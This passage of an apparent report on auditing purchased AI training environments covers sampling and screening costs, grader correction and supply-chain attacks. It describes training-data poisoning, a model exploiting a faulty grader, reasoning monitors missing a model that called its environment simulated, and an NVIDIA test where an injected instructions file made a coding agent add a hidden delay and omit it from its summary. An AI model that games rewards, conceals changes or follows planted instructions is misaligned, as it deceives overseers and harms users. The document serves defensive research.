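Sampling environments instead of runs would have made the problem much easier to find. SC Media reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in one evaluation scenario. Testing whether each environment could reach the internet would have taken one check per environment, before any run. Anthropic says that careful checks of all internet access paths would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

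The list of 141,006 runs was also incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that its July search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which staff found in August while preparing material for an outside investigation. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Even an audit that read all of the original 141,006 runs would have missed this incident.

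Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If those seven runs were the only ones, a random audit would have had to review about 167 million transcripts for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

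The scan worked because Anthropic knew what to look for, and internet access leaves recognisable traces. But a reader who trusts what the model writes can still miss an incident. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. The monitors would have missed the one Anthropic considers most worrying, because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated and they accepted this.

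### Sabotage or carelessness

In the earlier example, reviewers who read 1,485 of 100,000 tasks will see about three of the 200 poisoned ones. If natural defects are as common as wrong fixes were in the three training sets that Rajan examined, the reviewers will also see between 34 and 102 tasks with natural defects, and will have to distinguish the poisoned tasks from these.

Mistaken accusations would soon outnumber correct ones. Suppose reviewers identify half of the poisons as sabotage and mistake one natural defect in 20 for sabotage. If someone has attacked the set and the sample contains 102 natural defects, reviewers will make about five false accusations and one or two correct ones. If attackers have poisoned only one set in 20, about one accusation in 70 across all sets will be correct. These error rates are invented, but the imbalance will remain as long as careless builders are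 much more common than hostile ones.

As with the login patch, the nature of a flaw often doesn't show whether someone planted it. One rewarded patch in R2E-Gym sets a cookie for every subdomain of a website, although the setting is supposed to prevent that, and ordinary tests can easily miss this case.

Several flaws in one environment are better evidence of poisoning than a single flaw, but they also occur by chance. If 100 flawed tasks in a sample were scattered at random over 500 environments, there would be a 44 percent chance that at least one environment had three or more. Real defects cluster more than randomly scattered ones because a careless builder repeats the same mistake. A cluster therefore justifies a closer look at whoever built the environment, but does not yet justify an accusation.

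Judging intent is hard even with a complete record. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because Claude had regularly written that it was in a simulation. Its staff later reran the models from points inside the transcripts with altered evidence, and studied their internal activity. They concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and that the company should have been more cautious about what Claude believed. A developer can't use these methods to judge the intent of a contractor it suspects.

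None of the audits described here reports a confirmed case of deliberate poisoning in a supplied environment, but they were hardly designed to find one. Rajan's reviewers sorted patches into wrong, harmless and unclear, the POSEIDON auditors recorded pass, fail or uncertain, and both OpenAI and Zarov et al. grouped faults by type. None of these schemes had a category for sabotage, so a reviewer who found a poison would probably have recorded it as a bad test or a wrong answer.

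Even if the POSEIDON auditors had searched for poisons without missing any, and had found none, the 95% upper bound from the rule of three would still be about 490 poisoned items in the full collection.

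## What expert review costs and how cheap screening stretches it

Ruling out smaller poisons takes more reviews, and each review takes an expert's time. A developer can pay for more expert time or use cheap automatic checks to choose what the experts read.

### The price of a review

The repair of SWE-bench Pro, the coding benchmark in which OpenAI found so many broken tasks, gives a rough figure for review time. According to Rajan, the maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours on it and repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. Including repairs, that is about 33 minutes per task if they examined all 731, or about 50 minutes if they spent all the time on the 480.

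The calculations below use 33 minutes, which is probably low. These engineers were fixing tests rather than looking for sabotage, and a disguised poison could take longer to recognise. Rajan's later attacks also showed that flaws remained after their work.

If 10 of 100,000 tasks are poisoned, a random audit must review 25,900 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one of the 10. At 33 minutes per review, that takes 14,300 hours, or nearly eight working years for one engineer. At 50 minutes, it takes 21,800 hours.

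Barber and Denain collected prices for tasks and environments but not hourly rates for reviewers, so the figures here are based on an assumed rate of $100 an hour. At that rate, one review costs about $55 and the random audit costs $1.4 million.

Developers already spend far more than this on the tasks themselves. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, though one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a product as complex as Slack. One founder said contracts often reach seven figures a quarter. The environment company Mechanize estimates that developers also spend about $2,400 per task on computing during training.

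At these prices, a $55 review adds 1 or 2 percent to what a developer spends on a typical task. Reviewing all 100,000 tasks once would cost about $5.5 million, compared with at least $20 million to buy them and $240 million to train on them. A developer that buys expensive tasks could therefore afford to review every one if it could organise the work, but the review would still miss some poisons. It would take about 30 person-years, and one founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and controlling quality.

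The comparison looks much worse for tasks that a program generates in bulk. The POSEIDON pipeline produced nearly 100,000 items from public code, and having an expert read each one would probably cost far more than making them. Developers with sets like that need a way to choose which tasks experts read.

### A screen, expert review and a random draw

A screen is a cheap automatic check that runs on every task. In tiered screening, experts read every task the screen flags and a random sample of the tasks it passes.

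The workload and the chance of detection depend on three new quantities. The screen's recall, h, is the share of poisoned tasks that it flags. Its false alarm rate, a, is the share of all other tasks that it flags. The share of passed tasks that experts also read is g. The expected number of expert reviews is

a(N − k) + hk + g[(1 − a)(N − k) + (1 − h)k]

When poisons are rare, the workload is close to N[a + g(1 − a)], so it depends almost entirely on false alarms and the random draw.

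A poisoned task reaches an expert if the screen flags it, or if the screen passes it and the random draw then selects it. The expert recognises it with probability s, so the detection probability is

p = 1 − (1 − s[h + (1 − h)g])^k

Suppose ten of 100,000 tasks carry a poison, and a screen catches 60 percent of poisoned tasks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It flags about 2,000 tasks, which experts need about 1,100 hours to review. If the experts miss nothing, their chance of finding at least one poisoned task is 1 − 0.4^10, or over 99 percent, even if they review only the flagged tasks. A random audit without the screen takes 13 times as many hours to reach a 95 percent chance.

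Recall has the same effect in this formula as the sampling fraction has in a random audit. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of ten poisons, an auditor must either read a random 26 percent of the tasks or use a screen that catches 26 percent of the poisons. The screen saves work because the auditor doesn't also have to read 26 percent of the clean tasks.

On average, only six of the 2,000 flagged tasks would be poisoned, or about one in 330. The experts would therefore face the low-prevalence problem, though less severely than in a random sample, where one task in 10,000 is poisoned. If they recognise half of the poisoned tasks they read, the chance of detection falls to 97 percent, and if they recognise a quarter, it falls to 80 percent.

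The calculation also assumes that the screen catches or misses each poisoned task independently. If the attacker disguised all ten the same way, the screen might flag all of them or none, and the chance of detection could be as low as 60 percent.

Natural defects add to the experts' workload. Suppose 5 percent of the tasks have a natural defect and the screen flags 60 percent of those. Experts then have about 4,900 tasks to read, which takes 2,700 hours. The extra time is useful because the developer wants to fix those tasks anyway, but a budget based only on false alarms on sound tasks will be too small.

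### An attacker who tests against the screen

A supplier that can run the developer's screen before delivery can rewrite each poisoned task until it passes. If this lowers the screen's recall in the example from 60 to 5 percent, experts still read about 2,000 flagged tasks, but the detection probability drops to 40 percent.

The table compares three audits of a set of 100,000 tasks, ten of which are poisoned. The calculations assume that experts miss nothing and that the screen's misses are independent.

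| Audit | Expert reviews | Recall of 60% | Recall of 5% | Recall of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged tasks only | about 2,000 | over 99% | 40% | 0% |
| Flagged tasks and 1,000 random others | about 3,000 | over 99% | 46% | 10% |
| Random tasks, no screen | 3,000 | 26% | 26% | 26% |

A badly weakened screen can still be useful. Reading 2,000 random tasks would catch at least one of the ten poisons 18 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for reading the tasks the screen flags at 5 percent recall. Flagged tasks are a better use of an expert's time than random ones as long as recall exceeds the false alarm rate. If an attacker pushes recall below 2 percent in this example, the flagged tasks will contain fewer poisons on average than a random sample of the same size.

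Random reviews matter most when the screen misses every poisoned task. A set of 1,000 random reviews is unlikely to catch any of ten poisoned tasks, but it has an 87 percent chance of catching at least one of 200. Without random reviews, an attacker who had beaten the screen could plant any number of poisoned tasks with no risk of discovery.

The draw also gives an estimate of how much the screen misses. Suppose experts find real flaws in 300 of the 2,000 flagged tasks and in 10 of 1,000 tasks drawn from the 98,000 that passed. About 980 of the passed tasks are then flawed, so the screen caught about 300 of 1,280 flawed tasks, or 23 percent. With only ten flaws in the draw, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 14 to 39 percent. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro did not include such a draw. This kind of estimate mostly measures recall on natural defects, and recall on a disguised poison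 could be much lower.

As with model reviewers, the developer should keep the screen private and change it between deliveries. It should also report to the supplier only the defects that experts confirmed, including those found in the random draw, so that the supplier can't easily tell which ones the screen found. A list of every flagged task would show the supplier what the screen detects.

### Measured recall

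In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the POSEIDON researchers, measured the recall of several screens on websites that language models had generated for training web agents. They checked 80 of these websites by hand and labelled 1,286 defects, such as broken links, prices that differ between pages, and tasks that no sequence of clicks could complete. They then ran each screen on the same websites.

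The table gives recall and precision (the share of reported defects that were real). The times and token counts are averages for checking and repairing one environment.

| Screen | Precision | Recall | Minutes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in code | 96.1% | 39.4% | 0.5 | none |
| One GPT-4 reviewer | 78.4% | 66.7% | 12 | 41,800 |
| Majority vote of five GPT-4 reviews | 83.1% | 73.6% | 35 | 207,400 |
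| AutoGen, a general system of cooperating models | 86.7% | 79.5% | 28 | 154,200 |
| Rules plus four specialised reviewers | 91.5% | 87.2% | 18 | 116,400 |

The fixed rules test whether links lead anywhere and whether database fields exist. They rarely raise a false alarm, but they miss most defects that depend on meaning. The best system, designed by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, adds four GPT-4 reviewers with separate jobs. When one finds a defect, another rechecks only the parts the defect could affect. The system caught more defects than the majority vote and used a little over half as many tokens.

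These figures are a poor guide to false alarms in a search for poisons, because precision depends on how common defects are, and these environments had about 16 defects each. The 60 percent screen in the earlier example has a precision of 0.3 percent only because poisons are so rare. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the screens flagged sound items, which an auditor needs to know to budget expert hours.

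The recall figures may not apply to poisons either. The screens check for faults that stop a website from working, while an attacker wants the poisoned task to run smoothly so that the model learns from it. A task that rewards leaking a password could have working links and consistent prices.

Auriel W's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* suggests a simpler check on whole environments, based on years of reading rollouts, including work on Google's Gemini models. If more than 5 percent of attempts fail because of the environment and not the model, the developer should fix the environment first. In one example, a simulated customer database returns out-of-date records, so the model is punished for sensible decisions. Checking for this before expert review saves expert time, but it would also miss a poison that runs without errors.

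Rajan's comparison of rewarded patches with the reference solutions comes closer to testing for what a poison might do, because it checks whether rewarded work is correct. For each task, a language model wrote a short script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran the script on the reference twice and dropped any input whose results differed, which removes false alarms caused by randomness.

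The model calls for these scripts cost $45.88 for 873 rollouts, or about 5 cents each, not counting a small amount of computing time. A later audit of 384 rollouts cost $2.51, less than a cent each. At the first rate, screening 100,000 rollouts would cost about $5,300, as much as about 95 expert reviews at the assumed rate. The developer first needs a rollout of each task and a reference solution it can trust.

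This screen flagged 19.4 percent of the 873 patches, far more than the 2 percent in the worked example. At that rate, experts would have to read 19,400 of 100,000 tasks, only a quarter fewer than in the random audit. If the model that reviewed the flagged patches correctly identified the harmless ones, the screen wrongly flagged about 11 percent of all harmless patches.

Adding the model reviewer as a second screen reduces the expert workload. Sending experts only the 60 patches it labeled wrong would mean about 6,900 reviews per 100,000 rollouts, or 3,800 hours. An auditor looking for sabotage should also read the 18 it labeled unclear, which brings the total to 8,900 reviews and 4,900 hours.

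Each added screening stage can miss poisons, because an expert sees a poisoned task only if both the script and the model reviewer flag it. If the script catches 90 percent of poisons and the model reviewer flags 85 percent of those, the combined recall is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77 percent. If every patch that either of Rajan's two model reviewers called wrong was truly wrong, the first reviewer alone missed about a third of them.

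Running two screens side by side and reading whatever either one flags raises recall instead. If the screens have recalls h₁ and h₂ and miss independently, their combined recall is 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂). The combined false alarms are at most the sum of each screen's. This works best when the screens look for different things. Rajan's corrupted outputs exposed five weak science graders. An AI agent given an hour per task to find a way to cheat finished four of those five and scored zero on all four. The corruption check used 780 altered outputs and no language model, so it costs little to add.

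Screens that rely only on a model's judgement have had very uneven results. The panel tested by Huang and colleagues did well and raised no false alarms on 102 honest submissions, but by the rule of three that record is still compatible with a false alarm rate of about 3 percent, or 3,000 needless reviews in a set of 100,000. Rajan cites a study in which a language model identified malicious repair patches on SWE-bench Verified tasks with an accuracy of 55.4 percent, which is barely better than guessing if half the patches were malicious. Because this result is the closest to sabotage, it is a good reason not to assume a recall of 60 percent until the developer has tested its own screen on planted flaws.

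### Audits that correct a grader during training

A developer can also use audits to counteract a faulty grader while the model trains. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training in which an automatic grader passes or fails each attempt. They use "accepted error" to mean a wrong attempt that passes, and assume that the grader never fails a correct attempt.

Training raises the total probability of passing, and it rewards correct attempts and accepted errors equally. If the two swapped places, the prompts, attempts, scores and updates would all stay the same. Moya and colleagues use this to prove that no method using only those records can guarantee to detect accepted errors, or to reduce them without also reducing correct attempts. Their proof doesn't apply to a reviewer who understands the task, because that understanding is information the records don't contain.

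In their method, an audit supplies this information by revealing whether a passed attempt is correct. The training algorithm then changes its updates in three steps. Let g be the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the pass rate fastest, which is the direction ordinary training follows. From the audited errors, the algorithm estimates d, the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest. Moving straight against d could also make correct attempts rarer, so the algorithm first removes the part of d that lies along g:

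d′ = d − (d·g / g·g) g

It then moves the weights along g − λd′, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because d′ is perpendicular to g, the correction doesn't change how fast the pass rate is rising at that moment, so any reduction in accepted errors relative to ordinary training is matched by an equal increase in correct attempts. Accepted errors fall when λ(d′·d′) exceeds d·g, the rate at which ordinary training would increase them.

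Auditors can check a random sample of the passed attempts. If each attempt has a one in four chance of an audit, the algorithm counts each discovered error as four, and the estimate of d is right on average. With very few audits, the estimate becomes noisy, and a single update may go in the wrong direction. The formal guarantee is stricter and requires the audits to cover every accepted error the model produces.

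Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent wrong answers that the grader accepted and 40 percent answers that it rejected, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

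Without audits, the model ended up passing 99.4 percent of the time but answering correctly only 2.2 percent of the time. When auditors checked every passed attempt, it answered correctly 97.2 percent of the time. Checking a quarter of them lowered that by only two percentage points, to 95.2 percent.

In simpler simulations without a language model, correctness fell throughout training when accepted errors made up half of the passed attempts at the start. When they started at 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 10 percent it kept rising. A loophole that the model rarely uses at first may therefore do little harm, though these simulations are too simple to give a safe threshold for a real model.

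Auditing a quarter of passed attempts would be very expensive in a real run. Guo and colleagues' coding run produced 408,000 rollouts. If half of them passed, a quarter of those would be 51,000 audits, or about 28,000 expert hours, twice the cost of the large random audit. An automatic check at 5 cents each would cost about $2,700, but it would make errors, and the experiment assumed that every audit was right. Moya and colleagues note that inaccurate labels can weaken the correction.

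Detecting a poison in the same run would take far fewer audits than correcting for it. If 200 of the 10,200 tasks were poisoned and half of all attempts passed, auditing 1 percent of the passed attempts would take about 2,000 reviews, and about 40 of them would be of attempts at poisoned tasks. Auditors would have to look for harm as well as wrong answers, because that attack left the grader unchanged.

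The correction is better suited to natural defects that the developer can't easily repair. If an audit confirms a deliberate poison, the developer should remove the task and examine everything else from the same source, because the correction only addresses errors like those the auditors have found.

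## Environments that change after they pass an audit

An audit result applies only to the files that reviewers sampled from. Suppose reviewers read 1,485 of 100,000 tasks in March and find no poison. In April the supplier replaces 2,000 tasks, and 200 of the new ones are poisoned. The March audit would have had a 95 percent chance of catching an attack of that size if the poison had been there in March, but it could not catch this one because the poisoned tasks were added later.

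### What can change

Much of an environment comes from outside the files that a supplier delivers. A workspace may install software packages when it starts, or open a live web page during a task. It usually starts from a container image, which is a stored copy of the whole workspace. A label called a tag often identifies that image, and the publisher can move the tag to a different image.

| Part of the environment | How it can change after the audit | How a developer can keep it fixed |
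|---|---|---|
| Container image | The publisher moves a tag such as "latest" to a new image | Store a copy of the audited image |
| Software packages | The workspace installs whatever version is newest | Install only from a private store of approved versions |
| Web pages | The owner edits the page, or someone else buys the address | Save copies of the pages |
| Tasks generated during training | A program or model writes new ones | Generate the tasks before training and audit the list |
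| Grader that uses a language model | The provider replaces the model behind the same name | Run a fixed copy of the model |
| Tasks, tests and stored answers | The supplier sends a patch | Keep the audited version until someone has reviewed the patch |

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) studied image datasets that consist of web addresses and a description of the picture at each one. Anyone who trains on such a dataset downloads the pictures later. By then some of the addresses have expired, and an attacker can buy them and put up different pictures. The paper found that an attacker could control a modest fraction of the images in popular datasets this way. It called the attack split-view poisoning and reported that nobody was exploiting it at the time. A research task that sends a model to a live web page has the same weakness, because the page can change after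 an audit.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) explains that agents at the Chinese developer DeepSeek build training environments on the same infrastructure that trains the models, because people can't build enough by hand. An internal platform checks the quality of the environments and exports them for training. Because such a set of environments is never finished, an auditor has to sample environments as the platform exports them.

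A grader that uses a rented language model can change even if the environment's files stay the same. *ExploitBench* (2026), a test of hacking ability, doesn't use language models as graders, partly because their biases depend on the model. A developer that does use one could save 300 answers at the time of the audit and have the grader rescore them every day. If an update changes the scores of 1 percent of such answers, the 300 have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The developer first needs to know how often the unchanged model gives the same answer different scores. This check would miss an update that affects only answers containing a trigger.

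### Packages and build tools that attackers changed

Attackers have repeatedly altered software that users already trusted. In March 2025, attackers changed a popular build action, a ready-made step that projects run automatically when they build or test their code. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, they moved the tags of existing versions, from v1 to v45.0.7, to malicious code. A project that had chosen to stay on an old version could therefore still get the new code.

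Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes a larger campaign. On 19 March 2026 attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on a build action for Trivy, a security scanner. They also published a malicious version of Trivy, which the project's release system copied to several public stores of container images. Five days later they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. In *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM's developers say they believe the attack came through Trivy, which they used to scan their software.

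The LiteLLM attack reached at least one supplier of training data, Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Unconfirmed reports said the breach may have exposed some customers' datasets. Nolan describes stolen data, not altered tasks, but an attacker who steals a supplier's passwords may also be able to edit what the supplier delivers.

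On 21 October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM for a second time that year. The malicious build was available under three movable image tags, including "latest", for about two and a half hours, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). LiteLLM wrote that its own release system had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A digital signature shows who released a file, so it doesn't protect users when attackers control the release system.

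In November attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the toolkit worked as usual while the added code collected passwords and keys. An environment that used either version would have passed any test that only checked whether its tasks still ran.

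The attackers in these cases were after credentials, and none of the reports mentions a changed grader or reward. The cases are good evidence that attackers can reach software that environments may depend on, but not that anyone has used this route to poison a model.

An experiment by NVIDIA comes closer to the threat that concerns an auditor. NVIDIA described it in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published on 20 April 2026 according to Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026). NVIDIA's security testers wrote a malicious library and added it to a small project for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The library behaved normally on an ordinary machine, but when it detected that it was running inside Codex, it rewrote the file that gives the agent its instructions for the project. The testers had asked the agent to change a greeting, but it added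 a five-minute delay to the program. It was also instructed to leave the delay out of its summaries. The agent had no internet access during the test, but the attack still worked because the library was already installed.

OpenAI concluded that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised package. That seems right about the attacker's access, since the malicious code must already be running in the workspace. The attack should still worry auditors, because a reviewer who tried the environment on an ordinary machine would have seen nothing wrong. To find the problem, the reviewer would have had to read the library's code or run it in the same setting as the agent.

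### Sampling after a change

Each update is a new lot and needs its own sample. If the developer knows which tasks changed, it can sample only those. Reviewing about 30 random tasks from the 2,000 replaced in April would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the 200 poisoned ones, if reviewers miss nothing. Sampling from all 100,000 tasks would again take 1,485 reviews for the same chance.

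An attacker could spread the 200 poisoned tasks over ten updates of 2,000 tasks each. With 30 reviews per update, the developer still has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one poisoned task by the end, but only a 26 percent chance in any one update. Several poisoned updates may reach training before reviewers catch one.

A new version of a shared package can affect every task without changing any task files. Reviewers should read the changes to the package itself, because sampling task files would not reveal them.

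Not every change comes with an announcement, so a developer can also sample rollouts throughout training. If training produces m poisoned rollouts a day, reviewers recognise an average of m × f × s of them each day. The expected wait until they catch one is therefore

1/(m × f × s) days

If there are 100 poisoned rollouts a day, auditors sample 0.1 percent of all rollouts, and reviewers miss nothing, the first catch takes ten days on average. The chance of a catch is 63 percent within ten days and 95 percent within 30 days, by which time the training run may be over.

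The table shows how much review time a shorter wait requires if training produces 100,000 rollouts a day, 100 of them poisoned, and each review takes 33 minutes.

| Share of rollouts reviewed | Reviews a day | Expert hours a day | Expected wait if reviewers miss nothing | If they recognise a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 55 | 10 days | 40 days |
| 0.5% | 500 | 275 | 2 days | 8 days |
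| 1% | 1,000 | 550 | 1 day | 4 days |

Even the smallest sample would keep about seven experts busy full time. If the attacker's disguise fools every reviewer, the wait has no end.

The model keeps training on poisoned rollouts until an audit catches one. On average, it trains on 1/(f × s) of them before the first catch, however many arrive each day. With a 0.1 percent sample (f = 0.001) and perfect reviewers (s = 1), that is 1,000. Guo and colleagues' coding run contained 8,000 poisoned rollouts, so the first catch would come on average after about an eighth of them. Whether the backdoor already works by then depends on the attack.

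An attacker also benefits from making the change late in training. If the change happens three days before training ends, a 0.1 percent sample has a 26 percent chance of catching it in time. The developer can improve the odds by storing all the rollouts and reviewing them until it releases the model. If it catches the change after training, it could still stop the release, and it may be able to return to a copy of the weights saved before the change.

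Periodic checks of the outside software are a poor defence against short-lived changes. LiteLLM's image tags led to the malicious build for 154 minutes in October, and a check at a random time once a week would have had a 1.5 percent chance of falling within that period. The chance would have been 0.4 percent for the March versions, which PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, withdrew after about 40 minutes. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes an even shorter case at Tensorlake, whose platform runs AI agents in isolated environments. Researchers detected a malicious version of its developer toolkit about 11 minutes after publication.

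Quick detection of a bad package protects developers who wait a few days before they adopt a new version. But a workspace built in the minutes before the store withdraws the package still contains it afterwards. If a workspace instead installs its packages afresh for every rollout, only the rollouts from those minutes are affected, and a reviewer who opens the environment the next day will find it clean. The developer therefore needs a record of the package versions that each rollout used.

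### Freezing the audited version

A developer can avoid most of these problems by freezing what it audited. At delivery, it has to copy and fingerprint outside images, packages, web pages and grader models as well as the supplier's own files. Before each use, the training system recomputes the fingerprints and rejects anything that doesn't match. While everything matches, the set is the one reviewers sampled, so the detection probability they calculated still applies.

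The check takes little time. In *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) built one for skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that an agent loads. They warn that if a marketplace records only the web address of an approved skill, the publisher can change the skill without triggering a new review. Their software compares each skill with the approved version when an agent loads it, which adds at most 0.495 milliseconds of local work. At that speed, one check for each of the 408,000 rollouts in the coding run would take under four minutes. A container image is much larger than a skill, so computing its fingerprint takes longer.

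The fingerprint should identify the contents, because a version number may not be enough. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected by the March attack because its build installs fixed versions of its dependencies, and the attackers had published their code as new versions. Fixed version numbers would not have helped users of the build actions, because the attackers moved the tags of old versions to malicious code.

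The developer also has to store the packages themselves, since a list of names and versions may stop working. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks from real projects, lists unavailable packages and missing system libraries among the reasons old projects no longer run. The pipeline in *daVinci-Env* (2026) puts basic components into the starting image, so each build depends less on outside downloads. *ExploitBench* rebuilds its environments with the packages from the original build day. That prevents gradual drift, but a package can change within a day, so checking the fingerprint of the finished image is a stricter test.

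Freezing an environment doesn't remove a poison that was already there when reviewers looked. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* describes packages that stay harmless when tested alone and act only inside a real project. Checking such a package's fingerprint wouldn't expose the poison, because the fingerprint would match every time.

A frozen package can also download new code while it runs. The malware in LiteLLM's October release regularly checked a file on GitHub for the location of further code, and the attackers could have changed that location at any time. Blocking outside connections prevents this but rules out tasks that need the live web. A developer also cannot freeze a workspace that the supplier hosts or a grader model that another company runs. For those, it has to rely on continuous sampling and on contract terms that require the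 supplier to announce changes.

### Fixing real bugs in a frozen set

Freezing a set also preserves its natural defects. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format, then reviewed the hardest tasks and rejected roughly a third of them as broken. Four tasks from one benchmark reached human review, and in all four the converted version never produced the events that the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out. Fixing such a task changes its fingerprint, so the approval no longer covers it.

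An honest supplier then has to prove again that the task works. *BeyondSWE* shows roughly how much work this takes. The researchers build the image, run the relevant tests five times, and discard any task whose results vary. For most kinds of task, the tests for the missing change must also fail before the reference solution is applied and pass afterwards. Computers can do nearly all of this, but the procedure doesn't include a check for sabotage, so a poisoned patch could pass.

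Experts can probably read every patch. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes during their work on Avalon-M1. One expert spending 33 minutes on each could read them all in about four weeks, far less time than the large random audits take. Small changes are also easier to review one at a time. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, reviewers missed fewer attacks made in a single set of edits than attacks spread over a long history.

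Waiting for a review may burden suppliers more than the reading it involves. After the March attack, LiteLLM stopped all new releases while it reviewed its systems, and published a clean version by 30 March, six days later. A developer that freezes its environments delays every repair in a similar way, and meanwhile the model may be learning from a grader known to be wrong. The developer can remove the broken task immediately, since removal adds nothing for an attacker to poison, and put the repaired version back after review. If it instead lets urgent fixes skip review, an attacker can label a poison as an urgent fix.

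Security patches are harder to postpone. LiteLLM suspects, but has not confirmed, that the October attackers got into one of its own systems through a recently patched vulnerability. An old package can be fairly safe in a training workspace with no outside connections and no valuable passwords. If the workspace has either, the developer needs to install security patches quickly and review them as new material.

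## Contracts and penalties for outside suppliers

An audit can reveal a poison in a purchased environment, but the contract determines what the developer can do about it. The contract also determines whether reviewers may see all the files, how long they have, and whether the supplier must report a problem it discovers a year later.

### What a contract adds to an audit

Suppose a supplier delivers 2,000 tasks at $1,000 each, $2 million in all, and 20 of them carry a poison. The developer needs the right to inspect the whole delivery, including records of who wrote and edited each task, which may later help it trace a poison to its source. It also needs enough time to do the audit. Under Rivian and Volkswagen Group Technologies' *General Terms and Conditions of Purchase of Indirect Goods and Services*, which are ordinary purchasing terms, the buyer has ten business days to review a delivery,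 and anything it hasn't rejected by then counts as accepted. Auditing 1,485 of the tasks at 33 minutes each would occupy ten experts full time for those ten days.

If the developer pays only after acceptance, it doesn't have to recover money the supplier has already spent. Withholding payment can also serve as a penalty. When an audit finds two of a supplier's 20 poisoned tasks, the supplier would lose $2,000 if the developer could refuse only those two, but $2 million if one confirmed poison let the developer reject the whole lot.

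Some poisons will be found only after payment, so the developer may want a clawback, a right to recover money it has already paid. But a refund wouldn't cover the computing used in training. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task, training on the 2,000 tasks costs $4.8 million, more than twice their price. To recover that as well, the developer needs the supplier to accept liability for damage beyond the price.

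Buyers complain mostly about ordinary bad quality. Auriel W, in a commentary for environment builders, describes throwing away a supplier's work after it ruined a training run. A researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that builders often use AI to produce buggy copies of websites, resulting in "a large amount of useless bad environments". Neither source gives a count. Like the audit's acceptance rules, the contract should let the buyer reject an entire lot only for a poison, and provide for repairs or price reductions for other defects.

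### The terms that developers publish

Barber and Denain describe the market for environments as largely hidden from public view, so the best public evidence on contracts comes from developers' general terms for suppliers. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) covers many kinds of services and work products. It includes a clause on crowd work, so some suppliers of training data probably sign it, but it is unknown whether environment suppliers do.

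Under this agreement Anthropic may inspect work before accepting it, and the supplier may invoice only for accepted work. The supplier promises that its deliverables contain no "viruses or other malicious code", and Anthropic can terminate immediately if that promise proves false. This wording fits a poisoned software package well but a poisoned task badly, because a wrong stored answer or a grader that rewards insecure code isn't a virus. A contract for environments would have to mention material intended to train hidden or harmful behaviour.

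The agreement caps each side's liability at the total value of the contract and excludes indirect losses, which might include the cost of a spoiled training run. The cap doesn't apply to fraud, or to a breach of the sections on confidentiality, privacy and security. A supplier could therefore owe more than it earned if it broke the security rules and let an intruder in, but probably not if it only overlooked a poisoned task. The supplier must also cover claims that outsiders bring against Anthropic because of the supplier's negligence or misconduct. That might help if a customer sued over a backdoored model, but it wouldn't cover the cost of retraining.

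OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require suppliers to report a security incident within 48 hours. The definition of an incident centres on information that the supplier received from OpenAI or collected for it, so it might not cover an attack that altered tasks the supplier had written for general sale. A separate supply-chain clause is broader and requires prompt notice of any vulnerability that could compromise the integrity of the supplier's software or services. The repayment clause covers personal data. Under it, a supplier at fault must repay costs such as notices to affected people, call centres and credit monitoring, subject to the contract's liability limits.

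OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) sets stricter terms for subcontractors that provide professional services to OpenAI or its customers. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours and requires subcontractors to report gaps in their own safeguards. It also protects information that a subcontractor generates for OpenAI, which would include commissioned tasks if OpenAI applied these terms to environment suppliers. In both documents, OpenAI's right to check the supplier's records and facilities ends one year after the contract does. A developer that keeps using an environment for longer than that would need the right to last as long as the use.

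### How large the penalty must be

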